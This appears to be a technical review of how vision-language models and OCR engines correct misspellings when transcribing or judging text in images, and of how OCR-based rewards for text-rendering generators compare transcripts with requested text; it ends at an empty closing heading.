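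Tesseract returned the original word in 15% of its failures on look-alike letters, but in none of its failures on scrambled words. A system that confuses similar shapes will sometimes undo a look-alike substitution by accident. A restored word therefore does not prove that the language prior was responsible, and scrambled words are a cleaner test than look-alike letters.

### Tests with higher failure rates

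VLMs look much less reliable on other benchmarks. In *PP-OCRv6*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on images with deliberate misspellings, repeated characters and non-standard characters. GPT-5.5 transcribed 78.0% of the images correctly, Qwen3-VL-235B 80.6%, Kimi-K2.6 85.0% and MiniMax-M3 72.6%. Their own OCR engine, PP-OCRv6_medium, reached 93.2%.

The failure rates of 15% to 27% are far above FaithC4's 1%, but they are not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues picked images to provoke this kind of error and their score counts ordinary misreadings as well as corrections. The OCR engine also failed on 6.8% of the images, although the researchers say it does not tend to correct spelling. They work at Baidu, which develops PP-OCRv6, and used their own test set. The results are good evidence that large VLMs released by mid-2026 still correct spelling, but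 weak evidence of how often they do it.

Photographs of signs and labels resemble generated images more closely than printed pages do. In 2025, Liu, Shu and colleagues edited the text in photographs of signs, as in the MMOTEL example, and VLMs still answered with the original words. On their TextHalu-Bench, a set of 1,730 real images, GPT-4o scored 45.3 out of 100 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 43.2, while people scored 96.8. The small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 48.3, higher than both commercial models.

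GPT-4o's score of 45.3 is an average over two tasks. In one, the model must list all the words in an image, and every missed word lowers its score. The other is multiple choice, with wrong options that may look like the right answer or appear elsewhere in the image. The researchers also deliberately included hidden, faint and oddly lettered text. A model can therefore lose points without correcting anything, and the benchmark does not show how many points were lost to each cause, so the score does not mean that GPT-4o corrected more than half of the text.

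### Overriding legible letters and guessing illegible ones

A model can transcribe a plausible wrong word in two ways: by overriding, where it reports something other than the legible letters, or by guessing, where the letters are too damaged to read and it supplies a likely word instead of leaving a gap. Lee and colleagues designed FaithC4 to isolate overriding, and they contrast it with earlier tests that blurred or covered characters. A sharper image should reduce guessing but may not prevent overriding.

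Both failures occur in transcriptions of historical documents. *When Low CER is Not Enough* compares VLMs and OCR engines on 175 pages from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship, scanned from microfilm. The researchers asked the models to preserve the spelling and mark unreadable text as illegible. Several VLMs still corrected spelling mistakes, though inconsistently. In the paper's example of a patch with no readable text, most of the VLMs shown guessed, and different models supplied different words. VLMs also replaced clearly printed words, in some cases changing a person's name or a country to a different one. In lists of names, some added names that were not on the page.

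Even so, the VLMs were usually more accurate. The best, Qwen 3.6 with reasoning on, had a median character error rate of 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for docTR, the best OCR engine. Their mean error rates were similar, at 11.17% and 10.23%, because the VLM occasionally failed badly on a page. The study gives examples of corrections and inventions but doesn't count them, so it doesn't show how often they occur. It does show that a transcription with a low error rate can still contain changes of fact, since swapping one short name for another affects only a few characters.

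### Handwritten sums and newer models

The clearest evidence that newer models correct what they transcribe comes from arithmetic. In *DiploMat*, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026) assembled false equations from recorded handwriting, such as 37 × 9 = 533, and asked models to transcribe them. They counted a transcript as corrected when it contained the true equation, here 37 × 9 = 333. Their results, published in November 2026, include GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

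A model can also produce a true equation by accident, if it happens to mistake a 5 for a 3. To estimate how often this would occur, the researchers replaced the operator with a triangle, which removes the arithmetic, and recorded which digits each model confused. They then calculated the chance that a misreading made in this way would turn a false equation into the true one:

chance of an accidental repair = P(the false digit is read as the correct one and every other digit is right) ÷ P(at least one digit is misread)

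Suppose a model reads each digit correctly 98% of the time and mistakes a 5 for a 3 in 1% of cases. If an image shows the six digits of 37 × 9 = 533, the probability that the model misreads only the 5, and reads the correct answer of 333, is 0.01 × 0.98⁵, or about 0.009. The probability that it misreads at least one digit is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 0.114. About 8% of its misreadings would therefore correct the equation by chance. If the observed share is much higher, the arithmetic has probably influenced the reading.

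The main test had 300 false equations, which each model read three times. Ten open VLMs repaired between 0.9% and 8.0% of them. For nine of the ten, the researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that repairs were more than twice as common as chance would predict. The commercial models gave these results:

| Model | Repairs in 900 readings | Repairs expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 31 (3.4%) | 4.0 |
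| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 (1.1%) | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 (1.2%) | 1.6 |

The excess is clear for GPT-6 Luna and fairly clear for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol misread too few equations for the test to be conclusive. As in FaithC4, repairs were a small part of the problem. GPT-6.1 Sol copied 94.1% of true equations exactly but only 86.1% of false ones, a gap of 8 percentage points, while its repair rate was 1.1%.

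In 218 of the 431 repairs by the open models, the same model had read the digit correctly three times out of three when the operator and equals sign were missing, so illegible handwriting does not explain most of the repairs. The researchers also placed identical images of a digit in different equations. All ten open models were 2.1 to 29.1 percentage points more likely to report a different digit if that digit made the sum correct. When the question asked only for the digit, the effect was at most 4.4 points. So the models often had the visual information they needed but did not use it when writing out the whole equation.

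When the models were given typed copies of the false equations, with no image, none repaired more than 0.7% of them, so repair is not simply a habit of fixing bad arithmetic while copying text. Rates were higher on photographs of real handwritten solutions, where the open models replaced a wrong number with the correct one in 7% to 32% of readings. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama could not estimate how many of these replacements were accidental, but the models almost never wrote a different wrong number that was equally far from the one on the page.

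### From printed pages to generated images

If a judge corrected only 1% of misspellings, autocorrection would have little effect on most scores. The rate may be higher for generated images. Scrambling a word usually moves several letters, but a near-miss such as COEFEE has only one wrong letter, so it looks more like the intended word. Signs and labels also contain many short words, which Qwen3-VL-4B restored more often than long ones when asked about a single word. Decorative, curved or partly hidden lettering would also make the actual spelling harder to see.

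Other differences could make text in generated images easier to transcribe accurately. The lettering on a shop sign may be much larger than 9-point type, which would give the model more visual detail per letter. A sign with a single misspelling also lacks the dozens of strange words that may have disrupted transcription on FaithC4's pages. The rate for printed pages is therefore a starting point, and only tests on generated images can show whether it is too high or too low for them.

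The results for sums may apply more directly to receipts, price lists and charts, where one number can be calculated from others. If a generated receipt shows a wrong total, a VLM could likewise report the correct one. None of these tests covers malformed characters, because FaithC4 prints every wrong letter in an ordinary typeface and DiploMat uses digits written by people.

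## Judging with the requested words in view

In the transcription tests, a model had to work out each word from the picture and its surroundings. In informed judgement, the question supplies the word, so the judge can give a verdict without spelling out the letters in the picture. In the example with invented odds, naming COFFEE in the question made the wrong reading more likely than the correct one. Published tests confirm that judges often fail to mark down pictures with deliberate mistakes, but they provide little evidence about spelling.

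### What a score can hide

Unlike a transcript, a score of 5 out of 5 for a COEFEE sign does not show which letters the judge read. The judge may have read COFFEE, or it may have read COEFEE and treated one wrong letter as too minor to lower the score. It may not have checked the spelling at all, because general instructions for rating an image also cover composition, realism and missing objects.

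A coarse scale can also hide errors that the judge detected. Suppose a judge gives a café picture 4 out of 5 because a chair is distorted. If the sign is also misspelled, the judge may mention the misspelling in its written explanation and still give a 4. Someone who has only the scores would conclude that the judge missed the error.

### Deliberate mistakes in otherwise good pictures

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested judges on pictures that each contained one deliberate mistake. Half of their benchmark, FOCUS (April 2026), covers written answers to questions about images, and the other half covers generated pictures.

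For the second half, the researchers picked 750 prompts from seven existing benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image generated a "gold" picture for each prompt, and people reviewed the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote an editing instruction that would make the picture violate the prompt, and Gemini 3 Pro Image made the edit. One prompt asks for the word "Breathe" written in the condensation on a window, and the edit changes it to "Braethe". To illustrate a text error, the researchers use a shop sign that reads COEFEE instead of COFFEE.

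Human annotators compared each edited picture with its original. They kept edits that were subtle but should lower the score, and rejected those that were too obvious or had gone wrong. This left 1,844 pictures with a real error. The annotators set aside another 519 edits that did not contradict the prompt, such as changes to details it did not mention. A good judge should give those pictures the same score as the originals.

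The annotators saw both pictures side by side, with a description of the edit, so their approval shows that the errors are real, but not how many a person would notice in the edited picture alone. The errors are also harder to spot than a random sample would be, because text corruptions are defined as misspellings that keep the word's shape and length, which makes them easy to miss at a glance.

### Only 70 pictures test spelling

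FOCUS has 332 pictures in its text-rendering category, but most of them do not contain a misspelling:

| Type of error | Example | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Text corruption | RESERVEB for RESERVED | 70 |
| Incomplete rendering | KEEP for KEEP OUT | 92 |
| Background misrendering | BEAR LAKE 2 MILES floats in mid-air without its wooden board | 77 |
| Mislabelled symbols or diagrams | WILDLIFE EXPLORER for WILDERNESS EXPLORER | 93 |

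In the background cases, the lettering is perfect, and in the WILDLIFE example, the wrong word is a real one, so a judge's preference for real words would not hide the mistake. Only the 70 text corruptions correspond to near-miss spellings, and they make up less than 4% of the pictures with a real error. The difference between catching all of them and catching none would change a judge's overall failure rate by less than 4 percentage points.

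Khan and colleagues chart the failure rates for each broad category, averaged over the four judges, but give no number for text errors alone. When judges scored or compared pictures without a reference, text errors fell between violations of physics and common sense, which were the hardest category, and incoherent scenes, which were the easiest. Even a separate rate for the 70 misspellings would be imprecise, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way if a judge missed half of them.

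### Three methods of judging

The four judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, all at their highest reasoning setting. Khan and colleagues tried three methods and defined failure differently for each:

- In single scoring, the judge rates one picture from 1 to 5. It fails if the edited picture and the original get the same score.
- In pairwise comparison, the judge receives both pictures and picks the better one, or calls them equally good or equally unacceptable. It fails if it does not pick the original. The researchers ran every comparison twice, with the pictures in both orders.
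- In reference-guided scoring, the judge rates the edited picture with the original beside it as a model answer. It fails if it gives the edited picture a perfect score.

The researchers also varied the instructions. The plain version asked for an overall verdict, and another asked for separate verdicts on aspects such as accuracy, completeness and image quality. For the aspect version, they counted a failure in single scoring only if none of the relevant scores changed.

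| Judge | Single score, plain | Single score, by aspect | Pairwise, plain | Pairwise, by aspect | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.2% | 33.0% | 31.5% | 17.7% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.6% | 34.0% | 31.8% | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 42.2% | 36.1% | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 54.8% | 46.5% | 32.8% | 25.9% | 27.8% |

*Failure rates for all kinds of error together. They are not failure rates for text.*

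When the judges gave a single score without a scoring guide, they failed on about half the pictures. Adding a general guide to what each score from 1 to 5 meant made little difference. Under that guide, only pictures that match the prompt perfectly get a 5, so a judge that detected an error and followed the guide should have deducted a point.

A judge can fail without misreading anything, so the failure rates do not measure autocorrection. The plain instructions mention accuracy and completeness but not spelling. The aspect version's definition of image quality mentions rendered text, which might help judges catch misspellings, but the overall figures can't show whether it did.

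### Scores also change when nothing is wrong

Single scoring looks even weaker on the 519 harmless edits. The next table, calculated from Khan and colleagues' figures, shows the share of pictures whose score changed after an edit.

| Judge | Plain score: real error | Plain score: harmless edit | By aspect: real error | By aspect: harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.8% | 45.3% | 67.0% | 56.7% |
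| GPT-5.4 | 46.4% | 37.3% | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.9% | 36.0% | 57.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 45.2% | 31.7% | 53.5% | 39.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's plain score changed for 54% of the pictures with a real error, but also for 45% of those without one. Asking for a separate score on each aspect raised both figures by similar amounts. The gap between them was 9 to 14 points with either set of instructions, so most of the apparent improvement may come from having more scores that can change. But the figures do not separate rises from falls. If scores mostly fell after real errors but moved both ways after harmless edits, the judges told the two apart better than the table shows.

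Pairwise comparison has a similar drawback. When two pictures were equally good, judges given plain instructions failed to call a tie in 65% to 80% of cases, and judges asked for a separate verdict on each aspect failed in 81% to 89%. The instructions that were best at exposing real errors also produced the most false preferences. If two generators both spell COFFEE correctly, such a judge will usually still prefer one of the pictures, for reasons unrelated to the text.

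Khan and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison by aspect as the most reliable method. It found the most errors and did far better than random choice, which would fail half the time. But the pictures in each of their pairs are identical apart from one edit, which makes the error easier to find. Two pictures generated separately from the same prompt differ in lighting, layout and many other ways, so a wrong letter would be only one of many differences the judge might notice.

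### A correct picture did not make text errors easy

Khan and colleagues found that text errors were particularly hard for judges given a reference image, even though comparing the two signs letter by letter ought to help with spelling. They call this surprising and do not explain it.

The instructions may be partly responsible. Under them, the judge must compare objects, attributes, composition and visual quality, and can give the top score only to a picture that closely matches the reference. A picture that differs from the reference by a single letter arguably matches it closely. The judge might also misread the sign more often because the reference adds a second source for the word COFFEE. A transcript of both signs would help separate these explanations.

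The researchers also tried new reference images that were correct but looked different from the originals. The failure rate across all kinds of error fell from 21.7% to 16.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 27.8% to 17.3% for Qwen3.5-397B. A different-looking reference might make judges examine the content more carefully. It is equally possible that the judges deducted points for harmless differences between the pictures, which would also lower the failure rate because any score below 5 counts as a success.

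### Noticed errors and longer reasoning

Each judge also wrote a justification, so Khan and colleagues could look for errors that it had mentioned but not penalised. They gave the justifications from Gemini 3.1 Pro to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether each one identified a mistake. Counting these unpenalised errors as successes improved the results only slightly, with a larger gain for single scoring than for pairwise comparison. The true improvement may be smaller, because a justification counted if it mentioned any mistake, even if it missed the deliberate one.

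Some of the missed errors appear in the judge's explanation but don't affect its score. Most don't appear in the explanation at all, which is consistent with misreading but would also happen if the judge never examined the sign.

More reasoning did not reliably help. When the judges scored generated pictures individually, aspect by aspect and with a scoring guide, they did best at a medium reasoning setting, and the highest setting led to many failures. In pairwise comparison, low or medium settings generally worked better than high ones. The researchers could not determine why, as they had no access to the models' reasoning. Since the main tests used the highest setting, the failure rates might have been somewhat lower with less reasoning.

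### Agreement with human annotators

A judge that is shown the requested words can also answer specific questions instead of giving an overall score. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) breaks each prompt into yes-or-no questions, so a judge that notices a wrong word has a specific place to record it. The paper's benchmark, T2I-CoReBench, has 1,080 prompts and 13,536 questions. The 90 text-rendering prompts each ask for about 15 pieces of text on things like posters and shop signs.

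The judge receives the picture, the full prompt and one question at a time. Its instructions allow it to use the prompt to understand the question but not to fill in visual details, and require it to answer "no" whenever the evidence in the picture is unclear. The judgement is still informed, because the judge can see the requested text, but these instructions should discourage it from assuming that the text in the picture is right.

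Li and colleagues compared 16 judges with professional annotators on pictures by GPT-Image, OpenAI's 2025 generator. These pictures contain the generator's own mistakes, whereas those in FOCUS come from an editing instruction. The researchers reported balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct elements accepted + share of wrong elements rejected)

They chose this measure because most of the elements in the pictures were right, and plain accuracy then flatters a lenient judge. Suppose that 86 of 100 pieces of text are correct, which is close to GPT-Image's text-rendering score of 86.4 on the benchmark. Three invented judges would compare as follows:

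| Invented judge | Correct text accepted | Wrong text rejected | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 86 of 86 | 0 of 14 | 86% | 50% |
| Lenient | 86 of 86 | 6 of 14 | 92% | 71% |
| Strict | 74 of 86 | 14 of 14 | 88% | 93% |

The lenient judge has higher plain accuracy than the strict one, even though it misses more than half of the errors. A judge that doesn't use the image still scores 86%.

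A judge's balanced accuracy also sets an upper limit on the share of wrong elements it missed. Because the judge cannot accept more than 100% of the correct elements, that share is at most twice the gap between its balanced accuracy and 100%. The last column below gives this limit for some of Li and colleagues' text-rendering results.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy on text | Largest possible share of errors missed |
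|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.4% | 23% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.8% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.7% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 79.8% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 65.4% | 69% |

The actual shares could be much lower, because the judge may have rejected correct text in some of the disagreements. Li and colleagues do not report the two parts of balanced accuracy separately, so their results do not show which judges were lenient. They use Gemini 2.5 Flash for the benchmark, since it costs about a quarter as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Flash's only mistakes were accepting incorrect text, GPT-Image's score of 86.4 would mean that about 81% of the elements were right.

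The questions on text rendering cover layout as well as content, so a disagreement in the comparison might be about whether a heading is at the top of a poster rather than how it is spelled.

Reasoning looks more useful here than in FOCUS. The "Thinking" versions of three Qwen3-VL models, which reason before answering, scored 3.5 to 10.8 points higher on text than the "Instruct" versions. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Li and colleagues compared different versions of a model on narrow questions, while Khan and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning within the same model on broad ones. Reasoning may help more when a narrow question about one piece of text gives the model something definite to check.

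### Trust in accompanying text

Neither benchmark isolates the effect of giving the judge the requested text. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence. It tested ten VLMs on questions about images, with and without an extra passage of text. The passage supported the right answer, was irrelevant, or pointed to a wrong answer. A sentence before it warned the model that the passage might contain errors.

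One of their four tasks, DocVQA, consists of questions about scanned documents, including charts and tables, so it is the closest to reading signs. The table shows what happened when the passage was misleading. The last column is the text preference ratio:

text preference ratio = answers that follow the passage ÷ (answers that follow the passage + answers that follow the image)

The researchers calculated it only for questions where the model's answer from the passage alone differed from its answer from the image alone.

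| Model | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with a misleading passage | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 87.0% | 84.6% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 73.6% | 18% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.5% | 57.5% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.4% | 38.2% | 52% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 64.0% | 15.1% | 83% |

Qwen2-VL-7B was the most accurate model without the passage but lost 33 points when the passage was misleading. Being good at reading documents therefore did not keep it from being misled by the wrong text. Claude Sonnet lost less than 3 points, so not all VLMs have this weakness.

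Instructions made only a small difference. On a separate set of questions about everyday photographs, Qwen2-VL-7B preferred the passage in 16.8% of cases when told to focus on the text and in 14.2% when told to focus on the image. Warnings like those in T2I-CoReBench may therefore have a limited effect on some models. Deng and colleagues also found that the bias was stronger when the text came before the image. A developer could put the image first in a judge's input, although none of these studies tested whether that helps with misspellings.

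The size of the effect also depended on the task. When the models had to identify a website's brand from a screenshot, and the page's code contained misleading brand names, Qwen2-VL-7B lost only about 3 points, while Molmo-7B-D, another open model, lost 46.

These results do not directly give a failure rate for judges. A misleading passage makes a false claim about the image, whereas a prompt states what the image was supposed to contain, and a judge is asked to check for differences. That might make a judge less likely to be misled. But COEFEE differs from COFFEE by only one letter, and that mismatch is much easier to overlook than a completely different answer.

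### Testing the same pictures with and without the request

None of these three groups showed the same generated lettering to the same model with and without the requested text. Such an experiment would be fairly simple. It needs pairs of pictures that are identical except for one wrong letter, and people who do not know the requested text should first confirm that every letter is legible. Each model would then process every picture under four conditions, in separate sessions:

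| Condition | What the model receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | The picture | A transcript |
| Unrelated text | The picture and other text of the same length | A transcript |
| Informed | The picture and the requested text | A transcript |
| Verdict | The picture and the requested text | Whether the text matches exactly |

The main comparison is between the blind and informed conditions, because the model does the same task in both. If it transcribes COEFEE correctly when blind but reports COFFEE when informed, the requested text has changed its reading. The unrelated-text condition shows whether any added words would have the same effect. The verdicts show whether a model that can transcribe the wrong letter still accepts the sign when asked only for a yes or no.

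The correctly spelled pictures are needed to catch judges that reject correct text. They also allow a reversed test, in which the request contains the misspelling COEFEE and the sign reads COFFEE. A model that then reports COEFEE is copying the request, since a preference for common words would favour COFFEE.

Khan and colleagues have released their data, so a pilot could use their 70 misspelled pictures and the originals. A full test would probably need more. If a model restored 1% of misspellings when blind, as on the printed pages of FaithC4, and 5% when informed, 70 pictures would yield about one restored word when blind and three or four when informed. With 1,000 pictures, the expected numbers would be 10 and 50.

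In open models, researchers could also measure the probabilities of COFFEE and COEFEE with and without the picture, for both the blind and the informed question. If the requested text changes only the prior odds, the picture should shift the odds by the same factor in both cases. A smaller shift towards COEFEE in the informed case would mean the request also weakens the model's use of the picture.

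## What an OCR engine catches and misses

An OCR engine is more likely than most VLMs to transcribe a misspelling such as COEFEE exactly. It identifies characters in small strips of the image, and it never receives the requested text. But it can also miss a line of lettering, misread a decorative font or turn a malformed shape into an ordinary letter. How much each error matters depends on the program that compares the engine's output with the requested text.

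### From picture to characters

PP-OCRv5, a small engine from Baidu, often supplies the readings for text-rendering rewards. The *PaddleOCR 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) divides it into four stages: preparing the image, detecting regions of text, working out which way up each line is, and recognising the characters. Because most text runs in lines, one model only has to find the lines and another only has to read them. Both can be small, so the standard version has 5 million parameters (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, *PP-OCRv5*, 2026).

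The recogniser in the newer PP-OCRv6 takes a strip 48 pixels high and compresses it into a left-to-right row of positions. At each position, it calculates a probability for every character in a fixed dictionary and for a "blank", which means that no new character starts there. A rule called connectionist temporal classification (CTC) then merges identical neighbours and deletes the blanks. With a dash for the blank, C C O – E F – E – E becomes COEFEE. The last dash stops the final two Es from merging. If the recogniser misses the blank between the two Ms in MMOTEL, it outputs MOTEL, even without a language prior.

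An OCR engine can't output a character that its dictionary lacks. For example, the smallest version of PP-OCRv6 omits about 4,000 Japanese characters to save space. These dictionaries also have no entry for marking a character as malformed.

The engine also returns a confidence value, which Cui and colleagues calculate for PP-OCRv5 as the average probability of the characters in a line. An average can hide one doubtful letter. If five letters of a six-letter word have a probability of 0.99 and the other has 0.50, the confidence is 0.91. In a 30-character line with one such letter, the confidence is 0.97, about the level that Cui and colleagues associate with visually simple text.

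Finally, a program has to put the lines in order. This is usually easy on a page, but a poster with text in several corners may have no single correct order.

### How much language an engine uses

A language prior has fewer ways to influence this kind of engine than a VLM. The engine's recogniser predicts the characters at all positions at once, so its choice of one character can't make the next more likely. It outputs single characters, so a common word has no token of its own. It also receives only a strip of lettering, without the cups and menus that might suggest the word COFFEE.

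What surrounds a word strongly affects how VLMs read it. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, used GPT-Image-2 to make 781 scenes that each contain a misspelled word in a setting that suggests the correct one, such as "dolphiin" beside a dolphin. They asked 15 VLMs to read the text inside a red outline. On clear images, the models returned the correct spelling instead of the misspelling 8% to 59% of the time, far above the roughly 1% typical of printed pages. Replacing everything outside the outline with grey lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 29.6% to 11.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 12.2% to 2.6%.

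These images are generated, so they are closer than printed pages to what a judge evaluates. However, the researchers designed every scene to provoke the error. They also kept only images whose misspelling could be recovered from the text region alone, which probably makes the grey versions look easier than they otherwise would.

OCR engines still pick up some knowledge of language. PP-OCRv6's larger recognisers combine information from the whole line before choosing characters. During training, they also have a second decoder, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an implicit language model. Developers remove this decoder before use, but it has already shaped the layers that remain. Cheng and colleagues point out that some other recognisers use linguistic information directly to settle ambiguous characters. The effect on spelling seems small, at least for the two engines that Lee and colleagues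 tested, neither of which restored any scrambled English words.

### OCR systems that are VLMs

Many systems with "OCR" in their names are VLMs trained to transcribe. Liang and colleagues compared several of them with Baidu's engine on pages of ordinary English and pages of random letters, where knowing words doesn't help.

| System | Design | Precision on ordinary text | Precision on random letters |
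|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-v5 | Separate detection and recognition | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| MonkeyOCR 3B | End-to-end model | 97.4% | 80.0% |
| GOT-OCR | End-to-end model | 98.0% | 57.7% |
| HunyuanOCR | End-to-end model | 97.8% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, fewest visual tokens | End-to-end model | 88.0% | 19.8% |

Most of the end-to-end models did better than the engine on ordinary text and much worse on random letters. Random letters are a harder test than a misspelling, because a misspelling leaves most of the word intact. The drops therefore do not measure how often these systems would correct COEFEE. MonkeyOCR's smaller drop shows that end-to-end models differ widely.

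An "OCR reward" in a paper may use either an OCR engine or a VLM. In *VAR RL Done Right*, Sun, Qu and colleagues (2026) name PaddleOCRv5 as their reader but cite both the report on Baidu's engine and a paper on PaddleOCR-VL, a VLM. They probably used the engine, since their reward needs a confidence value for each word.

### What the comparison forgives

Most programs normalise the two texts before comparing them, which means removing differences that should not count. Sun and colleagues convert everything to lower case, which is sensible when a designer may set a slogan in capitals, but it also hides wrong capitalisation in a brand name. Dropping punctuation prevents a missing full stop from counting as an error, but it also makes $4.50 identical to $450. Removing spaces prevents line breaks from affecting the result, but NOW HERE then matches NOWHERE.

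*TextRefine* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removes spaces and ignores case when scoring text added to product posters. It also gives a requested phrase full marks for similarity if the phrase contains the detected text or the detected text contains the phrase. This helps when the engine splits a phrase in two or joins it to its neighbour. But as the formula is written, a detected COFF also earns full marks when the requested word is COFFEE.

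The plain string score depends heavily on word order. If the request is FRESH COFFEE and the engine returns COFFEE FRESH, the edit distance is 10 and the score is 0.17, although the picture may be perfect. A misspelled FRESH COEFEE scores 0.92.

### Matching words in pairs

To avoid this problem, Zhu and colleagues compare words instead of whole strings. Their program pairs each requested word with a word in the reading so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. Ten words on each side allow more than 3.6 million pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. The score is:

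word-matching score = 1 − (sum of distances between paired words + number of unpaired words) ÷ larger word count

The distance between two words is their edit distance divided by a length, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Each missing or extra word stays unpaired and adds a one-point penalty before the total is divided by the word count of the request or the reading, whichever is larger.

Word order no longer affects the score, so correctly spelled words in the wrong places now go undetected. If a menu should read TEA 2 COFFEE 4 but the picture shows TEA 4 COFFEE 2, every word has an exact match and the score is 1.

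Zhu and colleagues trained the generator Flux.1 [dev] with PP-OCRv5 as the reader and changed only how the reward compared the transcript with the requested text. Word matching raised the accuracy of the generated text from 0.602 to 0.644, but the score for well-formed characters stayed at 0.976. The accuracy measure favours the new version because it uses the same matching formula as the reward. The unchanged character score is expected because both versions compare the same kind of transcript.

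### A reward that includes confidence

Sun and colleagues trained NextFlow, a generator that builds a picture as a series of increasingly fine grids, with a reward that also uses the engine's confidence values:

reward = completeness + similarity − penalty

- Completeness is the average, over the requested words, of the engine's confidence in an exact match. A word with no exact match counts as 0. If a word appears more than once, the lowest confidence counts.
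- Similarity is also an average over the requested words. For each one, the program finds the closest word in the reading and multiplies their similarity by the engine's confidence. Similarity here is one minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer word.
- The penalty is 0.6 × (surplus characters + missing characters) ÷ (characters in the reading + characters requested). It ignores the order of the characters.

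The definition of the penalty does not specify how to count a replaced letter. In the example below, a replacement counts as one extra character and one missing character.

Suppose the request is FRESH COFFEE and the engine returns FRESH COEFEE, with a confidence of 0.98 in each word. Only FRESH matches exactly, so completeness is 0.98 ÷ 2, or 0.49. The similarity of COEFEE to COFFEE is 5/6, so the similarity term is 0.98 × (1 + 5/6) ÷ 2, or 0.90. The reading has one E too many and one F too few, and each text has 11 letters, so the penalty is 0.6 × 2 ÷ 22, or 0.05. The reward is 1.33, compared with 1.96 for a correct reading.

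| Reading | String score | Word-matching score | Confidence-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRESH COFFEE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| FRESH COEFEE | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.33 |
| COFFEE FRESH | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| FRESH COFFEE COFFEE | 0.42 | 0.67 | 1.83 |
| FRESH | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

The confidence-aware reward penalizes near-miss spellings heavily, because a word with a single wrong letter loses its whole share of completeness. A clearly printed duplicate adds only the small penalty, but if the second COFFEE is faint, with a confidence of 0.60, completeness falls from 0.98 to 0.79.

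A reward based on confidence can also rank a misspelled sign above a correct one. Suppose a sign spells both words correctly in an ornate font, and the engine's confidence in each is 0.60. Its reward is 1.20, less than the 1.33 for the plainly lettered sign with the misspelling COEFEE.

With this reward, NextFlow's word accuracy on CVTG-2K rose from 55% to 78%. Sun and colleagues did not test the parts of the reward separately, so we can't tell whether the confidence values caused the gain. CVTG-2K also uses OCR, so it may miss the same errors as the reward.

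### Lettering that the engine misses or misreads

An OCR engine usually reads a distorted F as the known character it most resembles, which is often F itself. A missing stroke may lower the probability of F from 0.99 to 0.70, but the transcript stays the same. Zhu and colleagues found that PP-OCRv5 hardly ever flagged malformed characters.

An engine can also miss text altogether. Zhang and colleagues show PP-OCRv5 missing curved lettering on a tyre, small text on an electronic display and words in an artistic font. Their detection score combines the share of text regions found with the share of the engine's boxes that are correct. The small version of PP-OCRv5 scored 91.0% on printed English, 82.7% on warped text and 52.5% on artistic text. The larger PP-OCRv6_medium scored 93.7%, 88.6% and 69.0%, so artistic text remains harder to detect than warped text.

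Image size also affects detection. When Zhang and colleagues enlarged test images to 2.83 times their original size, the detection score of PP-OCRv5's larger version fell from 85.9% to 67.3%, while PP-OCRv6_medium lost less than 2 points. The reading can also depend on how tightly the engine crops a detected line. The larger version of PP-OCRv5 gave the same reading at every crop margin for only 55% of samples, and PP-OCRv6_medium did so for 75%.

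The engines differ more on sideways text. Cui and colleagues report error rates for document text rotated by 270 degrees, on a scale from 0 (a perfect transcript) to 1 (a complete failure). The rate was 0.14 for PP-OCRv5, 0.97 for Tesseract and 1.00 for EasyOCR, another widely used engine. Layout caused the document reader MinerU to fail in Liang and colleagues' test. It treated each page as a single box, and its precision was below 10% even on ordinary text.

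The next table shows how accurately engines and VLMs recognised the characters in Zhang and colleagues' test set.

| System | Printed English | Artistic text | Easily confused characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv5, small version | 86.0% | 54.0% | 55.7% |
| PP-OCRv5, large version | 85.1% | 64.0% | 59.4% |
| PP-OCRv6_medium | 94.1% | 71.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.2% | 69.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | 53.0% | 49.1% |

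Decorative fonts are hard for both OCR engines and VLMs, and the best engine is less than 2 points ahead of the best VLM shown here. The difficulty may be partly due to a shortage of training examples. Artistic text makes up only about one in 15,000 of the training samples for PP-OCRv5, although the developers show rare categories more often during training. PP-OCRv5 was slightly worse on artistic text than its predecessor, despite large gains elsewhere.

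### False acceptance and false rejection

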